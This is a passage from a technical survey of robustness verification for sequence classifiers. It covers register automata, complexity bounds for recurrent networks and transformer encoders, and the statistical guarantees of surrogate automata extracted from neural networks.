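Dijkstra's algorithm also requires non-negative edge weights. The definition of an RAA guarantees non-negative increments only for values that satisfy the guard, but the graph evaluates increments at base values, which may lie on the guard's boundary. The weight at a boundary point is still non-negative because it is a limit of non-negative numbers. For example, the transition with guard curr₁ > curr₂ adds curr₁ − curr₂, which is 0 when the graph uses the transition with curr₁ = curr₂.

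With negative weights, a shortest path might not exist. If an RAA gave deletions weight 1 and insertions weight −1, repeated insertions would lower the total without bound. With non-negative weights, some shortest path visits no vertex twice, as in the finite-alphabet case. The search therefore ends even under DTW, where the neighbourhood contains sequences of every length.

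## The computational complexity of deciding robustness

The shortest-path search takes time polynomial in the size of the graph. Hong and colleagues bound the graph's size by O(|v||Q||C|^(k+1)) vertices and O(|v||Δ||C|^(k+2)) edges, where Q and Δ are the states and transitions of the product automaton and k is the number of its registers. For the five standard costs, k equals the number of registers in the classifier.

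The vertex bound has one factor |C| for each register and one for the pending letter. For |v| = 50, |Q| = 10 and |C| = 60 it gives:

| Registers | Vertices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 million |
| 2 | 108 million |
| 3 | 6.48 billion |

The O-notation does not show the contribution of the tangent tags. When the registers and a pending letter have the same base value, there are 13 possible orders for one register, 75 for two and 541 for three.

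The bounds are loose in other respects. Only the DTW automaton reads an entry of w more than once, so under the other four costs the pending letter stays blank and the vertex count drops by a factor of about 60. The edge bound is too large by a factor of |C| for every cost. A transition either reuses a pending letter, which has |C| possible values, or starts with a blank one and picks one of |C| values, so an exponent of k+1 is enough. The exponent still grows with k, and there are good reasons to think that no algorithm avoids this.

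### Emptiness as a robustness problem

The *emptiness problem* asks whether an automaton accepts no sequence at all. Hong and colleagues note that robustness includes emptiness as a special case, but they don't say under which cost. A suitable cost can be defined by an RAA with a single state and two unguarded transitions that each add 0, one moving the head on v and the other the head on w. Every sequence then costs 0, so every neighbourhood contains all sequences.

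To decide whether a DRA accepts anything, we first run it on v = 0. If it accepts v, the answer is yes. If it rejects v, its complement accepts v, and under the zero cost the complement is robust at v exactly when the original DRA accepts nothing.

Demri and Lazić prove in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* that emptiness is PSpace-complete, even for deterministic register automata that compare values only for equality. For a fixed number of registers, a nondeterministic algorithm can decide emptiness in logarithmic space. Their algorithm guesses a run step by step and stores the current state and which registers hold equal values, but not the values themselves.

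Over the ordered rationals, the algorithm must also track the order of the values in its registers. *Church Synthesis on Register Automata over Linearly Ordered Data Domains* (2020) shows that an automaton of size exponential in the number of registers recognises exactly the sequences of order constraints that rational values can satisfy. Checking that each step is consistent with the next is enough because the rationals, unlike the whole numbers, are dense.

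The same idea shows that robustness can be decided in polynomial space for every cost that an RAA computes. When k is part of the input, the graph has exponentially many vertices, but a single vertex and the running total of the cost both fit in polynomial memory, so a search can guess the path edge by edge.

Demri and Lazić prove the lower bound using a Turing machine whose tape has only m cells. Deciding whether such a machine halts is PSpace-hard. In their proof, the input sequence lists the successive contents of the tape, and an automaton with m + 2 registers checks that each follows from the one before.

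The simulation is shorter if guards and assignments may use constants. The DRA has one register per cell, holding 0 or 1, and its state records the machine's state and head position. On each entry, whatever its value, the DRA tests the register under the head, assigns the new bit and moves to the next state. Once the machine halts, the DRA stays in an accepting state.

This DRA ignores its entries, so hardness does not depend on the artificial zero cost. Under DTW, the one-entry sequence v = 0 is at distance 0 from every longer sequence of zeros. If the machine does not halt in its first step, the classifier "the machine has not halted yet" accepts v and, for any positive radius, is robust at v exactly when the machine never halts. Robustness under DTW is therefore PSpace-complete when k is part of the input.

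The result depends on how registers are defined. Demri and Lazić point out that in an earlier model by Sakamoto and Ikeda, where all registers must hold different values, deciding whether an automaton accepts at least one sequence is only NP-complete. (A problem is in *NP* if every yes-answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly.) Those registers cannot store a tape directly, because a tape repeats the same two symbols. DRAs allow several registers to hold the same value.

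Hong and colleagues conclude in the 2025 version that the exponential growth in k is unavoidable. This follows only if some problems in PSpace have no polynomial-time algorithm, which nearly everyone believes but nobody has proved.

### A classifier with one very long witness

A small DRA may accept only one sequence, and that sequence may be exponentially long. The following automaton uses its k registers as a binary counter, with r₁ as the lowest bit. Every guard also requires curr = 0.

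| From | Guard | Assignment | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| carryᵢ | rᵢ = 0 | rᵢ := 1 | restᵢ₊₁ |
| carryᵢ | rᵢ = 1 | rᵢ := 0 | carryᵢ₊₁ |
| restᵢ, for i ≤ k | none | none | restᵢ₊₁ |
| restₖ₊₁ | none | none | carry₁ |

The run starts in carry₁ with all registers at 0. The only accepting state is carryₖ₊₁, which has no outgoing transitions. Adding 1 to the counter takes one entry per bit and one more to return to carry₁, which makes k + 1 entries. After 2ᵏ − 1 additions all bits are 1. The next pass finds a 1 in every register and reaches carryₖ₊₁ after k entries. The total is

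(k+1)(2ᵏ − 1) + k = (k+1)2ᵏ − 1.

For k = 2, the counter reads three entries for each of the three steps (00 to 01, 01 to 10, and 10 to 11) and two for the final pass, so it accepts only the sequence of eleven zeros. For k = 20, the automaton has 41 states and 60 transitions, and the only sequence it accepts has 22,020,095 entries.

Now take the complement of this automaton as the classifier and v = 0 as the input. Only one sequence has the other label, and its distance from v depends on the cost:

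- Under Hamming, Manhattan and last-letter cost, it is ∞, because the lengths differ. The classifier is robust at v for every radius.
- Under edit distance, it is (k+1)2ᵏ − 2, the number of zeros to insert.
- Under DTW, it is 0, because the witness only repeats the single entry of v.

A witness has exactly |v| entries under the three position-by-position costs. Under edit distance, its length differs from |v| by less than δ, so at δ = 1.5 it differs by at most one. Under DTW, v and δ alone don't bound the length, but if a witness exists, there is one with fewer entries than the graph has vertices. The number of vertices is polynomial for fixed k, but if k can grow, just writing out the witness may take exponential time.

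### When the cost fixes the length

Hong and colleagues remark that costs such as Hamming distance are easier. The witness has the same length as v, so the search can proceed position by position without cycles, and they describe this search as "polynomial in k as well". But a graph without cycles can still be very large, because the search has to distinguish up to |C|ᵏ combinations of register values at each position. A reduction from a well-known hard problem suggests that no other method avoids this difficulty.

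That problem is *3-SAT*, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables x₁, …, xₖ satisfies a formula of m clauses. Each clause joins three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. From the formula, we build a DRA with k registers and k + m + 1 states in a row.

1. On entry i, for i from 1 to k, the DRA accepts only a 0 or a 1 and stores it in rᵢ.
2. On each of the next m entries, it checks one clause and moves on only if the stored bits satisfy it. The value of the entry does not matter.
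3. The last state is accepting and has no outgoing transitions.

A guard cannot express "or", so the DRA has three transitions per clause, and determinism requires that at most one of them can fire. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the guards are

- r₁ = 1,
- r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0,
- r₁ = 0, r₂ = 1 and r₃ = 1.

Exactly one of them holds if the clause is true, and none if it is false. The whole automaton has 2k + 3m transitions and accepts a sequence of length k + m exactly when its first k entries are a satisfying assignment.

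The classifier is the complement of this DRA. Let v be the sequence of k + m entries all equal to 2. The classifier accepts v because 2 is not a bit. With Hamming radius δ = k + m + 1, the neighbourhood of v contains every sequence of length k + m, so the classifier is robust at v exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

Robustness under Hamming cost is therefore *coNP-hard* if k is part of the input, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose no-answers have short, checkable proofs. Unless P = NP, it has no polynomial-time algorithm, so the remark by Hong and colleagues cannot be right in general. The problem is also in coNP. A witness to non-robustness has only |v| entries, and these can be simple fractions between the known constants because the DRA only compares values. A program can run the DRA on the witness and count the changes in polynomial time.

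The remark does hold for some costs and radii. Under last-letter cost, only the last entry can change. The verifier runs the DRA on the earlier entries, so every register holds a known number, and then compares the guards with the interval around the last entry. This takes polynomial time for any number of registers. The same is true of Hamming and edit distance at δ = 1.5, the radius Hong and colleagues used in their experiments. This radius allows at most one edit, which leaves only polynomially many cases because all that matters about the new value is its order relative to the constants and the entries of v.

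Restricting the problem to a small radius does not make it easier under Manhattan cost. We can change the reduction so that a positive entry means true and a negative entry means false, and take v to be the all-zero sequence, which the DRA rejects. The entries can be arbitrarily close to 0, so every satisfying assignment gives a witness within any positive radius, including δ = 1.

Edit distance falls between Hamming cost and DTW. If δ is small, the witness is short, and the argument for coNP applies. But a δ with 30 binary digits can allow a billion insertions. With v = 0 and δ larger than the number of configurations of the Turing machine, the neighbourhood contains a sequence long enough for the machine to halt, if it ever does.

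| Cost | Length of a witness | Complexity with k part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Last-letter | \|v\| | polynomial time |
| Hamming | \|v\| | coNP-complete |
| Manhattan | \|v\| | coNP-complete |
| Edit, δ at most polynomial in the input size | within δ of \|v\| | coNP-complete |
| Edit, δ written in binary | within δ of \|v\| | PSpace-complete |
| DTW | no bound from v and δ | PSpace-complete |

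If k is fixed, every row becomes polynomial. But the degree of the polynomial matters in practice, and the reductions so far use only the constants 0, 1 and 2. They don't rule out an algorithm that takes time 2ᵏ times a fixed polynomial, which would be much faster than |C|ᵏ.

A reduction from the *clique problem* makes such an algorithm unlikely. This is the problem of deciding whether a network of N points contains k points that are all connected to one another. The points are numbered from 1 to N, and the DRA stores k of them in its registers. Then, for each pair of registers rᵢ, rⱼ and each pair of unconnected points a, b, it uses one entry to check that rᵢ = a and rⱼ = b do not both hold. Each check needs only two transitions, one with the guard rᵢ ≠ a and the other with the guard rᵢ = a and rⱼ ≠ b. Each point also counts as unconnected to itself, so that no point can fill two registers.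 In all known algorithms for the clique problem, the exponent of N in the running time grows with k.

Other kinds of memory raise the complexity further. Chatterjee and colleagues study the edit-distance problem between whole languages, which is PSpace-complete for finite automata. They show that the problem becomes ExpTime-complete if only the automaton for the inputs has a stack, and undecidable if the automaton for the target language has one.

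### Recurrent networks with unlimited precision

A *recurrent neural network* reads a sequence one entry at a time and updates a state, a fixed-length list of numbers. In the simplest case, the update consists of weighted sums and the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). In the 2025 version, Hong and colleagues say that robustness is generally undecidable for recurrent networks and transformers because they are Turing-complete, meaning that they can simulate any Turing machine. Whether this applies depends on the numerical precision, the architecture, and above all which sequences are in the neighbourhood.

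With unlimited precision, a single number can encode an entire tape. A register can hold such a number, but a guard can only compare it with other numbers, not read its digits. A network can read them if the encoding is suitable. Siegelmann and Sontag used base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1, so the bits 1, 0 become 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. A number that starts with the digit 1 is then at most 1/2, and one that starts with 3 is at least 3/4. A few ReLUs can compute a function that is 0 up to 1/2 and 1 from 3/4 onwards, which gives the first bit exactly. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and no continuous function can do that.

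*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) uses this encoding to simulate any Turing machine by repeatedly applying one ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer. Bournez and colleagues ask whether some starting point in a given region ever reaches a target region. In verification, the starting region is typically a box, and most numbers in a box encode no tape because they contain digits other than 1 and 3. A continuous function cannot map the whole box to valid encodings unless it is constant. Bournez and colleagues therefore use one of the four coordinates as a flag that becomes and stays positive once the simulation reads an invalid digit.

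The complexity of the reachability question depends on whether the number of steps is limited and how that limit is written. If the limit is in unary, so that 1,000 steps take 1,000 marks to write, the problem is NP-complete. If it is in binary, where ten digits are enough, the problem is complete for *NExpTime*, which is like NP but allows exponentially long proofs and checking times. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable.

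These networks receive only a starting point and no entries while they run. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable even for a single starting point and integer weights. It follows that robustness under DTW is undecidable for recurrent sequence classifiers. A recurrent network can ignore the value of each entry, apply the update once per entry, and label a sequence "reached" if its final state lies in the target region. Under DTW, v = 0 is at distance 0 from every longer sequence of zeros. If v is not labeled "reached", this classifier is therefore robust at v exactly when the target is unreachable.

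Under Hamming and Manhattan cost, the same network's robustness is decidable. All sequences in the neighbourhood have |v| entries, so we can unroll the network's |v| updates into a single feedforward network. Deciding the robustness of such a network is coNP-complete if it uses ReLU activations. Robustness is also decidable under edit distance, because the sequences in the neighbourhood have only finitely many lengths. Turing completeness therefore makes robustness undecidable only for costs that, like DTW, allow sequences of every length.

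Even for a fixed length, a reduction from 3-SAT can again establish hardness. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 how to build a network whose output is positive exactly on the satisfying assignments of a formula. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on that reduction to prove that a counting version of recurrent-network verification is hard.

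Common recurrent networks such as the LSTM use smooth functions like tanh instead of ReLU. Bournez and colleagues note that exact verification then involves equations whose decidability depends on contested hypotheses. They therefore allow a tolerance δ on the output. The verifier must answer yes if some input brings the output within δ of the target, and no if no input brings it within 2δ. Otherwise, either answer is allowed. For tanh and other common smooth functions, this version is NP-complete with six neurons per layer, both for a single pass and for a number of steps given in unary.

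### Transformer encoders

A *transformer* processes all positions of a sequence together. In each layer, *attention* updates every position with information from others, weighted by how well the positions match. The proofs that transformers are Turing-complete concern models with an encoder and a decoder, which can write intermediate results and read them again. A sequence classifier usually has only an encoder, with a fixed number of layers, so those proofs do not apply to it.

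Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the problem of deciding whether an encoder accepts any word. Under the zero cost, this is equivalent to deciding robustness at any word the encoder rejects. The problem is undecidable for encoders with *hardmax* attention, which divides all the weight equally among the best-matching positions.

Their proof uses a tiling problem. The problem is to decide, given a finite set of tiles and rules for which tiles may lie next to or above one another, whether there is a valid triangle with rows of 1, 2, 3, … tiles that starts and ends with prescribed tiles. No algorithm can decide this in general. The encoder reads the triangle row by row as one word. The first two layers use position numbers to compute each tile's row and column. Attention then retrieves the next tile in the same row, one position ahead, and the tile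 in the same column of the next row, which is i + 1 positions ahead of a tile in row i if rows are numbered from 0. Small ReLU networks check the rules, and the encoder accepts a word exactly when it describes a valid triangle.

All numbers in the simulation grow polynomially with the length n of the word, so the problem remains undecidable even if the encoder computes with only O(log n) bits. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for softmax, the smooth version of attention that most transformers use.

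Undecidability does not carry over to DTW as easily as it does for recurrent networks. At v = 0, only repeated zeros add nothing to the distance, but a tiling needs several different symbols, and the distance they add accumulates over a word of unbounded length.

### Bounded length and finite precision

Limiting the length of the word makes the encoder problem decidable, with the same complexities that Bournez and colleagues found for limiting the number of steps. The table compares the classifiers on the problem of deciding whether some sequence gets a given label. For the iterated network, "length" means the number of steps.

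| Classifier | Limit in unary | Limit in binary | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRA, k part of the input | NP-complete | PSpace-complete | PSpace-complete |
| Iterated ReLU network, exact | NP-complete | NExpTime-complete | undecidable |
| Encoder with hardmax | NP-complete | NExpTime-complete | undecidable |
| Encoder with fixed-width arithmetic | in NP | in NExpTime | decidable, NExpTime-hard |

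The DRA differs from the networks in the second column. A DRA reads each entry once and must store anything it uses later in k registers, so a search can guess an exponentially long sequence one entry at a time and discard most of it. An encoder, however, can access any position, and an iterated network can store exponentially many digits in its starting point.

Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. A recurrent network whose state consists of 64 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ states. If its inputs also have a fixed number of bits, it is a finite automaton, and robustness is decidable even under DTW. A search that guesses the sequence one entry at a time needs only polynomial memory. The network can still simulate a Turing machine with m cells by using one number per cell, so the problem remains PSpace-hard.

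For encoders with fixed-width arithmetic, Sälzer and colleagues show that any sufficiently long accepted word contains a part that can be removed without changing the result. If the position numbers repeat with a period p, which counts towards the size of the encoder, the shortest accepted word has at most exponential length, and the problem is in NExpTime. With arbitrary position numbers, the problem is NExpTime-hard but still decidable, because the limited number of bits means that the position numbers eventually repeat or stop changing.

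## Automata extracted from neural networks and the guarantees they carry

The exact robustness check is fast for a register automaton with few registers, but complete verification of a neural network can take exponential time, and many users have only black-box access to the network. A *surrogate* avoids both problems. A learning algorithm builds an automaton that reproduces the network's labels, and an exact algorithm then analyses the automaton. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the alternative to adapting verification methods to networks. With a surrogate, users can analyse neural networks using decades of work on *model checking*, which automatically checks whether a finite-state system satisfies a formal property. However, the result is about the automaton, and a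 conclusion about the network requires a further argument.

### Extracted automata as oracles

Perturbing a string can change its correct label, so not every label change is an error. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore counted an error only when the perturbation changed the network's label but not that of a deterministic finite automaton (DFA).

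They worked with the Tomita grammars, seven regular languages over {0, 1} that are a standard test for recurrent networks. Their extraction method needs white-box access:

1. Run the network on many strings and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the recorded states into K clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton.
3. Count the transitions between clusters for each symbol and keep the frequent ones.
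4. Minimise the resulting automaton.

There were 130 extractions for each grammar, one for each combination of 13 values of K and ten random initial states. Second-order recurrent networks worked best, and 75% of the DFAs extracted from them made no errors on the test strings. This share ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the grammar.

Wang and colleagues tested robustness to one edit on strings of length 200, much longer than the training strings. Most networks kept their label on at least 96% of the strings. The exception was an Elman network, the simplest type, on a grammar in which an even run of 0s must follow every odd run of 1s. It was robust on only 4% of the accepted strings. Its score fell as the strings grew longer, so they attribute the failure to poor generalisation to long strings.

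The oracle in these tests was the true DFA of each grammar. Wang and colleagues propose using an extracted DFA when the true one is unknown, but then a disagreement on a perturbed string may come from an error in either the network or the extraction. After they flipped four training labels, one network and its extracted DFA agreed on only 40% of the test strings for one grammar.

A computer can check robustness at edit distance 1 without a surrogate. A binary string of length 200 has at most 602 neighbours at that distance, and it can query the network on all of them. Surrogates become useful when the neighbourhood is infinite or too large to check exhaustively.

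### Checking the property while learning

An extracted automaton has to be accurate everywhere if the property is unknown in advance. *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2021) saves effort by checking the property on every intermediate automaton during extraction. The property is a DFA P that accepts all permitted words, and the network satisfies it if P accepts every word the network accepts.

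Their learner is *L\**, an algorithm by Angluin that asks two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks for the label of one word, and an *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed DFA is correct, with a counterexample if it is not. If the language is regular, L\* finds its smallest DFA after polynomially many steps. A network can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries, so the method replaces the latter with the following procedure for each proposed DFA H:

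1. Check exactly whether P accepts every word that H accepts.
2. If it does not, take a word w that H accepts and P rejects, and query the network on w. If the network accepts w, it violates the property. If not, w is a spurious counterexample, and L\* uses it to improve H.
3. If P accepts everything that H accepts, draw random words and look for one that the network accepts and H rejects. Such a word also goes back to L\*. If none turns up, report that the property holds.

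The positive verdict gives a statistical bound on the probability that the network accepts a word P forbids. H accepts only permitted words, so it rejects every word P forbids. Sampling bounds the probability that the network accepts a word H rejects, which includes every forbidden word the network accepts. The bound holds even if H accepts far more words than the network does.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared the method with plain random testing and with extracting a full automaton before checking it. They trained networks on 30 random DFAs and checked 138 properties, with a limit of ten minutes each.

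| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check while learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found slightly more violations, but its counterexamples were ten times as long. The surrogates also helped explain the errors. In one case the counterexample was abcee, and the word abce formed a loop in the learned DFA. The network wrongly accepted every repetition of abce that the researchers tried, from one to a hundred. Of the 109 counterexamples, 81 led to a similar family of misclassified words.

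*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a method that learns only the set of words that the network accepts but the property forbids. If the learned set is non-empty, the method outputs real violations. If it is empty, the probability of a violation has a proven upper bound.

A network is robust at a word w if it gives every word within distance r of w the same label as w. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network ε-robust if the probability that a random word is within distance r of w and gets a different label from w is below ε. They certified networks for several regular languages at words of 50 to 500 letters, with r from 1 to 5 and ε = 0.01. On the two simplest languages, their method took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 and 32.5 seconds for two purely statistical methods.

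Under their default distribution, which draws letters uniformly, this definition guarantees almost nothing. A word of 50 letters over {a, b} has 2,369,936 words within Hamming distance 5, out of about 10¹⁵ words of that length. The neighbourhood therefore has a probability of at most about two in a billion, so every network is 0.01-robust at that word, even one that mislabels all the word's neighbours. The guarantee is informative only if the reference distribution concentrates on the neighbourhood, as it does in the two statistical methods.

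### Learning a register automaton

All these methods assume a finite alphabet. *Efficient Adversarial Sequence Generation for RNN with Symbolic Weighted Finite Automata* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2022) handles numeric series by dividing the range of values into equal blocks and searching the blocks for sequences that change the label. As with the bins discussed earlier, the order of two values is lost when they fall into the same block. Hong and colleagues instead learn a DRA, which can compare the values directly.

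Their main learner starts with 738 sequences, half of them accepted and half rejected. The user fixes the number of states and registers and the constants that guards may use. This leaves finitely many automata, but usually too many to try them all. With two states, one register and no constants, there are 9 possible guards and 2 possible assignments for each ordered pair of states, which makes 419,904 combinations before excluding the nondeterministic ones. With five states and two registers, there are about 10⁵⁴ combinations.

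The learner searches this space by *simulated annealing*, scoring each automaton by the fraction of the sample it labels correctly. It starts from some automaton and makes one random change, called a *mutation*, at each step. A mutation either makes an accepting state non-accepting (or the reverse), or replaces all outgoing transitions of one state with another deterministic set. The learner keeps the change if the score does not fall. If the score falls by Δ, the learner keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the *temperature* T decreases over time.

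Hong and colleagues start at T = 1, multiply by 0.995 to cool, set a minimum of 10⁻⁵ and allow up to 50,000 steps. If the temperature falls at every step, the probability of accepting a worse automaton develops like this:

| Step | Temperature | One more sequence wrong | 74 more sequences wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 459 | 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.37 |
| 919 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.00004 |
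| 1,378 | 0.001 | 0.26 | practically 0 |

Early on, the search accepts almost any mutation, even one that makes the automaton worse. Later it accepts only small losses, and by the end almost none. The 2025 version of the paper used *hill climbing*, which accepts only improvements. Hill climbing gets stuck when a better automaton is two mutations away and neither mutation helps by itself. Annealing can still reach that automaton, although it may end at one that is only locally the best.

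Hong and colleagues compare this learner with two others. One translates the learning problem into a logical formula and passes it to the Z3 solver. The formula has variables for the guard and assignment between each pair of states, and for the state and register contents after each prefix of each sample sequence. Its constraints require the automaton to be deterministic, to follow its own transitions, and to label the samples correctly. Any solution gives a DRA consistent with the samples in the formula. The formula grows with every prefix, so the Z3-based learner adds the samples in small batches. It stops after seven batches, or earlier if the automaton labels more than 90% or 95% of the whole training sample correctly, depending on the benchmark.

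The other alternative is active learning with RALib, a tool that extends the ideas of L\* to register automata and chooses its own queries. For example, to test what happens when the sequence 1, 4 is followed by a value between the two, it may query a concrete number such as 2.5. It adds states and registers only when a counterexample requires them, so the user does not have to set their number in advance.

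Active learning works better with an exact oracle than with a network. In the 2025 version, where the network answered the queries, RALib never finished on the networks trained to recognise sequences with three peaks. Some of its queries were sequences unlike the training data, and the networks' answers on these did not fit any DRA, so its hypothesis kept growing. The revision uses the true language to answer queries instead. The annealing learner can return an automaton that mislabels a few samples, so it does not need a perfect fit.

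### The validation loop

A learned DRA is a candidate surrogate. Its score on the training sample overstates its accuracy, since the learner chose it to fit that sample. The loop therefore tests every candidate on new sequences, drawn independently from a *reference distribution* that represents typical inputs. For each new sequence w:

1. Query the network on w and compare its label with the candidate's.
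2. If the labels differ, record a disagreement. When the 31st occurs, stop the round and return the disagreements to the learner.
3. If the labels agree, run the exact checker on the candidate at w with radius δ.
4. If the checker finds a witness w′, query the network on w′. If the network also changes its label, stop and report w and w′. If it does not, w′ is a *spurious witness*, and the learner receives it as a new training example.

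If a candidate gets through 600 sequences with at most 30 disagreements and no witness, the loop accepts it.

Suppose the network accepts exactly the strictly increasing sequences, but the candidate automaton accepts any sequence whose last entry exceeds 5. Both accept 1, 4, 6. Under last-letter cost with δ = 1.5, the checker finds the witness 1, 4, 5, which the candidate rejects. The witness is spurious because the network still accepts it. The learner can use this sequence, with the network's label, as a counterexample to the candidate's rule.

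The procedure reports *non-robust* if the network confirms a witness, *robust* if the loop accepts a candidate, and *inconclusive* if it runs out of time or reaches the ten-round limit.

A network can be judged "non-robust" even if few of its inputs are fragile. If an accurate surrogate has a witness at 1% of the inputs, the chance that 600 samples include none of those inputs is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The search ends at the first confirmed witness, so the verdict is the same whether the network is fragile at 1% of its inputs or at all of them.

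### What 600 samples guarantee

Acceptance supports two statistical statements about inputs from the reference distribution. They depend on the required agreement p, the tolerance γ, and the two error probabilities ε and η. Hong and colleagues set p to 0.95 and the other three to 0.05.

*Agreement.* Let q be the probability that the surrogate and the network disagree on a random input. The loop tolerates an observed rate of at most 1 − p = 0.05. Suppose the true rate q exceeds 1 − p + γ = 0.10. The candidate then passes only if the observed rate is at least γ below the true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−2nγ²) for n independent samples. Requiring it to be at most ε gives

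n ≥ ln(1/ε) / (2γ²) = 599.1,

which explains the 600 samples, and 5% of 600 gives the limit of 30 disagreements. A candidate that agrees with the network on less than 90% of inputs therefore passes with a probability of at most 0.05.

*Robustness of the surrogate.* Let λ be the probability that the surrogate and the network agree on a random input but the surrogate is not robust there. One such sample is enough to prevent acceptance, so a candidate passes with probability at most (1 − λ)⁶⁰⁰. This is below η whenever

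λ > 1 − η^(1/600) ≈ 0.005.

The surrogate agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, and on at most 0.5% of all inputs it agrees but is not robust. The probability that the surrogate both agrees with the network and is robust on a random input is therefore at least 0.90 − 0.005 = 0.895. Each of these two bounds can fail with probability 0.05, so the confidence in both together is 0.90.

The 2025 version of the paper also bounds, for each label, the non-robust share of agreed inputs with that label. This bound can be much weaker for a rare label, rising from 1.2% with 300 agreed samples of the label to 11.6% with 30.

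"Confidence" here refers to the probability of accepting a given bad candidate, not the probability that an accepted candidate is good, although the wording of the 2025 theorem suggests the latter. Suppose a learner produces 980 bad candidates and 20 good ones, and each goes through the loop once. If 5% of the bad ones pass, the accepted surrogates include 49 bad ones and at most 20 good ones. How far to trust an accepted surrogate therefore also depends on how often the learner produces good candidates.

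### The cost of repeated rounds

The calculation so far covers one round. If the loop rejects a candidate, the learner produces another, which gets its own 600 samples and its own chance of passing by luck. Hong and colleagues note that these error probabilities add up. If each round has an error probability of up to 0.10, the union bound on the total error reaches 1 after ten rounds, so the guaranteed confidence is 0.

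To restore a confidence of 0.90, we can divide both error probabilities by ten, to ε = η = 0.005. This raises the number of samples per round to ln(200)/0.005, or about 1,060.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues include a correction of this kind in their sample size, which grows with each equivalence query. It allows an error of γ/2 in the first comparison, γ/4 in the second, and so on, so the total is at most γ for any number of comparisons. They tolerate no disagreement, which greatly reduces the number of words they need to sample. For error parameters of 0.0005, their first comparison needs about 16,600 words, whereas the formula from Hoeffding's inequality gives 16.6 million.

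For the loop of Hong and colleagues, a sharper inequality makes the extra samples almost unnecessary. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every disagreement rate, and it is loose for rates near 0 or 1. The Chernoff bound uses the actual rates. With a true disagreement rate of 10%, it limits the chance of seeing at most 30 disagreements in 600 samples to

exp(−600 · [0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90)]) ≈ 0.00004,

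instead of 0.05. Over ten rounds this adds up to less than 0.0005. The robustness test has no such slack, but we can set η = 0.005 per round and accept a slightly weaker bound of λ ≤ 0.0088. The original 600 samples per round then still guarantee a probability of at least 0.891, at a confidence of almost 0.95 over all ten rounds.

All of this requires new validation samples in every round. If the loop reused old samples, the learner would already have received some of them as counterexamples, so the candidate would not be independent of the samples used to test it.

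### From the surrogate to the network

A confirmed witness is valid even if the surrogate approximates the network poorly, because the network itself assigns different labels to w and w′ and the distance D(w, w′) is below δ, which proves that the network is not robust at w.

The step from a robust surrogate to a robust network needs three premises:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network and the surrogate agree at w. | one query |
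| The surrogate gives the same label to every sequence in Bδ(w). | the exact checker |
| The network and the surrogate agree at every sequence in Bδ(w). | none |

The loop queries the network at the samples and at the witnesses the checker returns. If the surrogate is robust at w, the checker returns no witness, so the loop may never query the network on any neighbour of w. The agreement bound does not help, since the reference distribution may rarely produce those neighbours.

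In this example, the loop accepts a perfect surrogate even though the network is fragile at every input the network accepts. The reference distribution produces sequences of two or more whole numbers in which neighbouring entries differ. The surrogate accepts exactly the strictly increasing sequences. The network accepts the same sequences except those whose last entry has a fractional part between 0.4 and 0.5. The cost is last-letter cost with δ = 1.

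The network and the surrogate agree on all whole-number sequences, so no sample shows a disagreement. The surrogate is also robust at every sample, because the last two entries differ by at least 1 and changing the last entry by less than 1 cannot reverse their order or make them equal. The loop is therefore certain to accept the surrogate. But the network accepts 1, 4, 6 and rejects 1, 4, 6.45, which is at distance 0.45. Adding 0.45 to the last entry also makes the network reject all the other accepted inputs.

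The 2025 version of the paper says that a robust surrogate certifies the network's robustness. The revision withdraws this claim and says that the guarantee applies to the surrogate.

Property-directed verification avoids the gap for properties of single words, such as "every opening tag has a closing tag". A violation of such a property is one word that the network wrongly accepts, and sampling directly bounds the probability of such words. A violation of robustness, however, involves a typical input and a neighbour that may be very atypical, so a bound that covers only typical inputs is not enough.

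We could extend the loop to draw a random neighbour of each sample and compare the two labels on that neighbour too. In the example, if the last entry is drawn uniformly from within distance 1 of its original value, a tenth of the neighbours of an accepted input reveal the problem, so the loop would almost certainly find it with 600 samples. It would almost certainly miss the problem if the network rejected only fractional parts between 0.4 and 0.400001.

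With more access to the model, a surrogate can come with a bound on its error. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) constructs a probabilistic surrogate for a text-generating model by following the model's token probabilities and pruning branches below a threshold. The paper proves an explicit bound on the resulting gap between surrogate and model. The method needs those token probabilities, whereas the loop of Hong and colleagues needs only labels.

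## Experiments on extracted register automata

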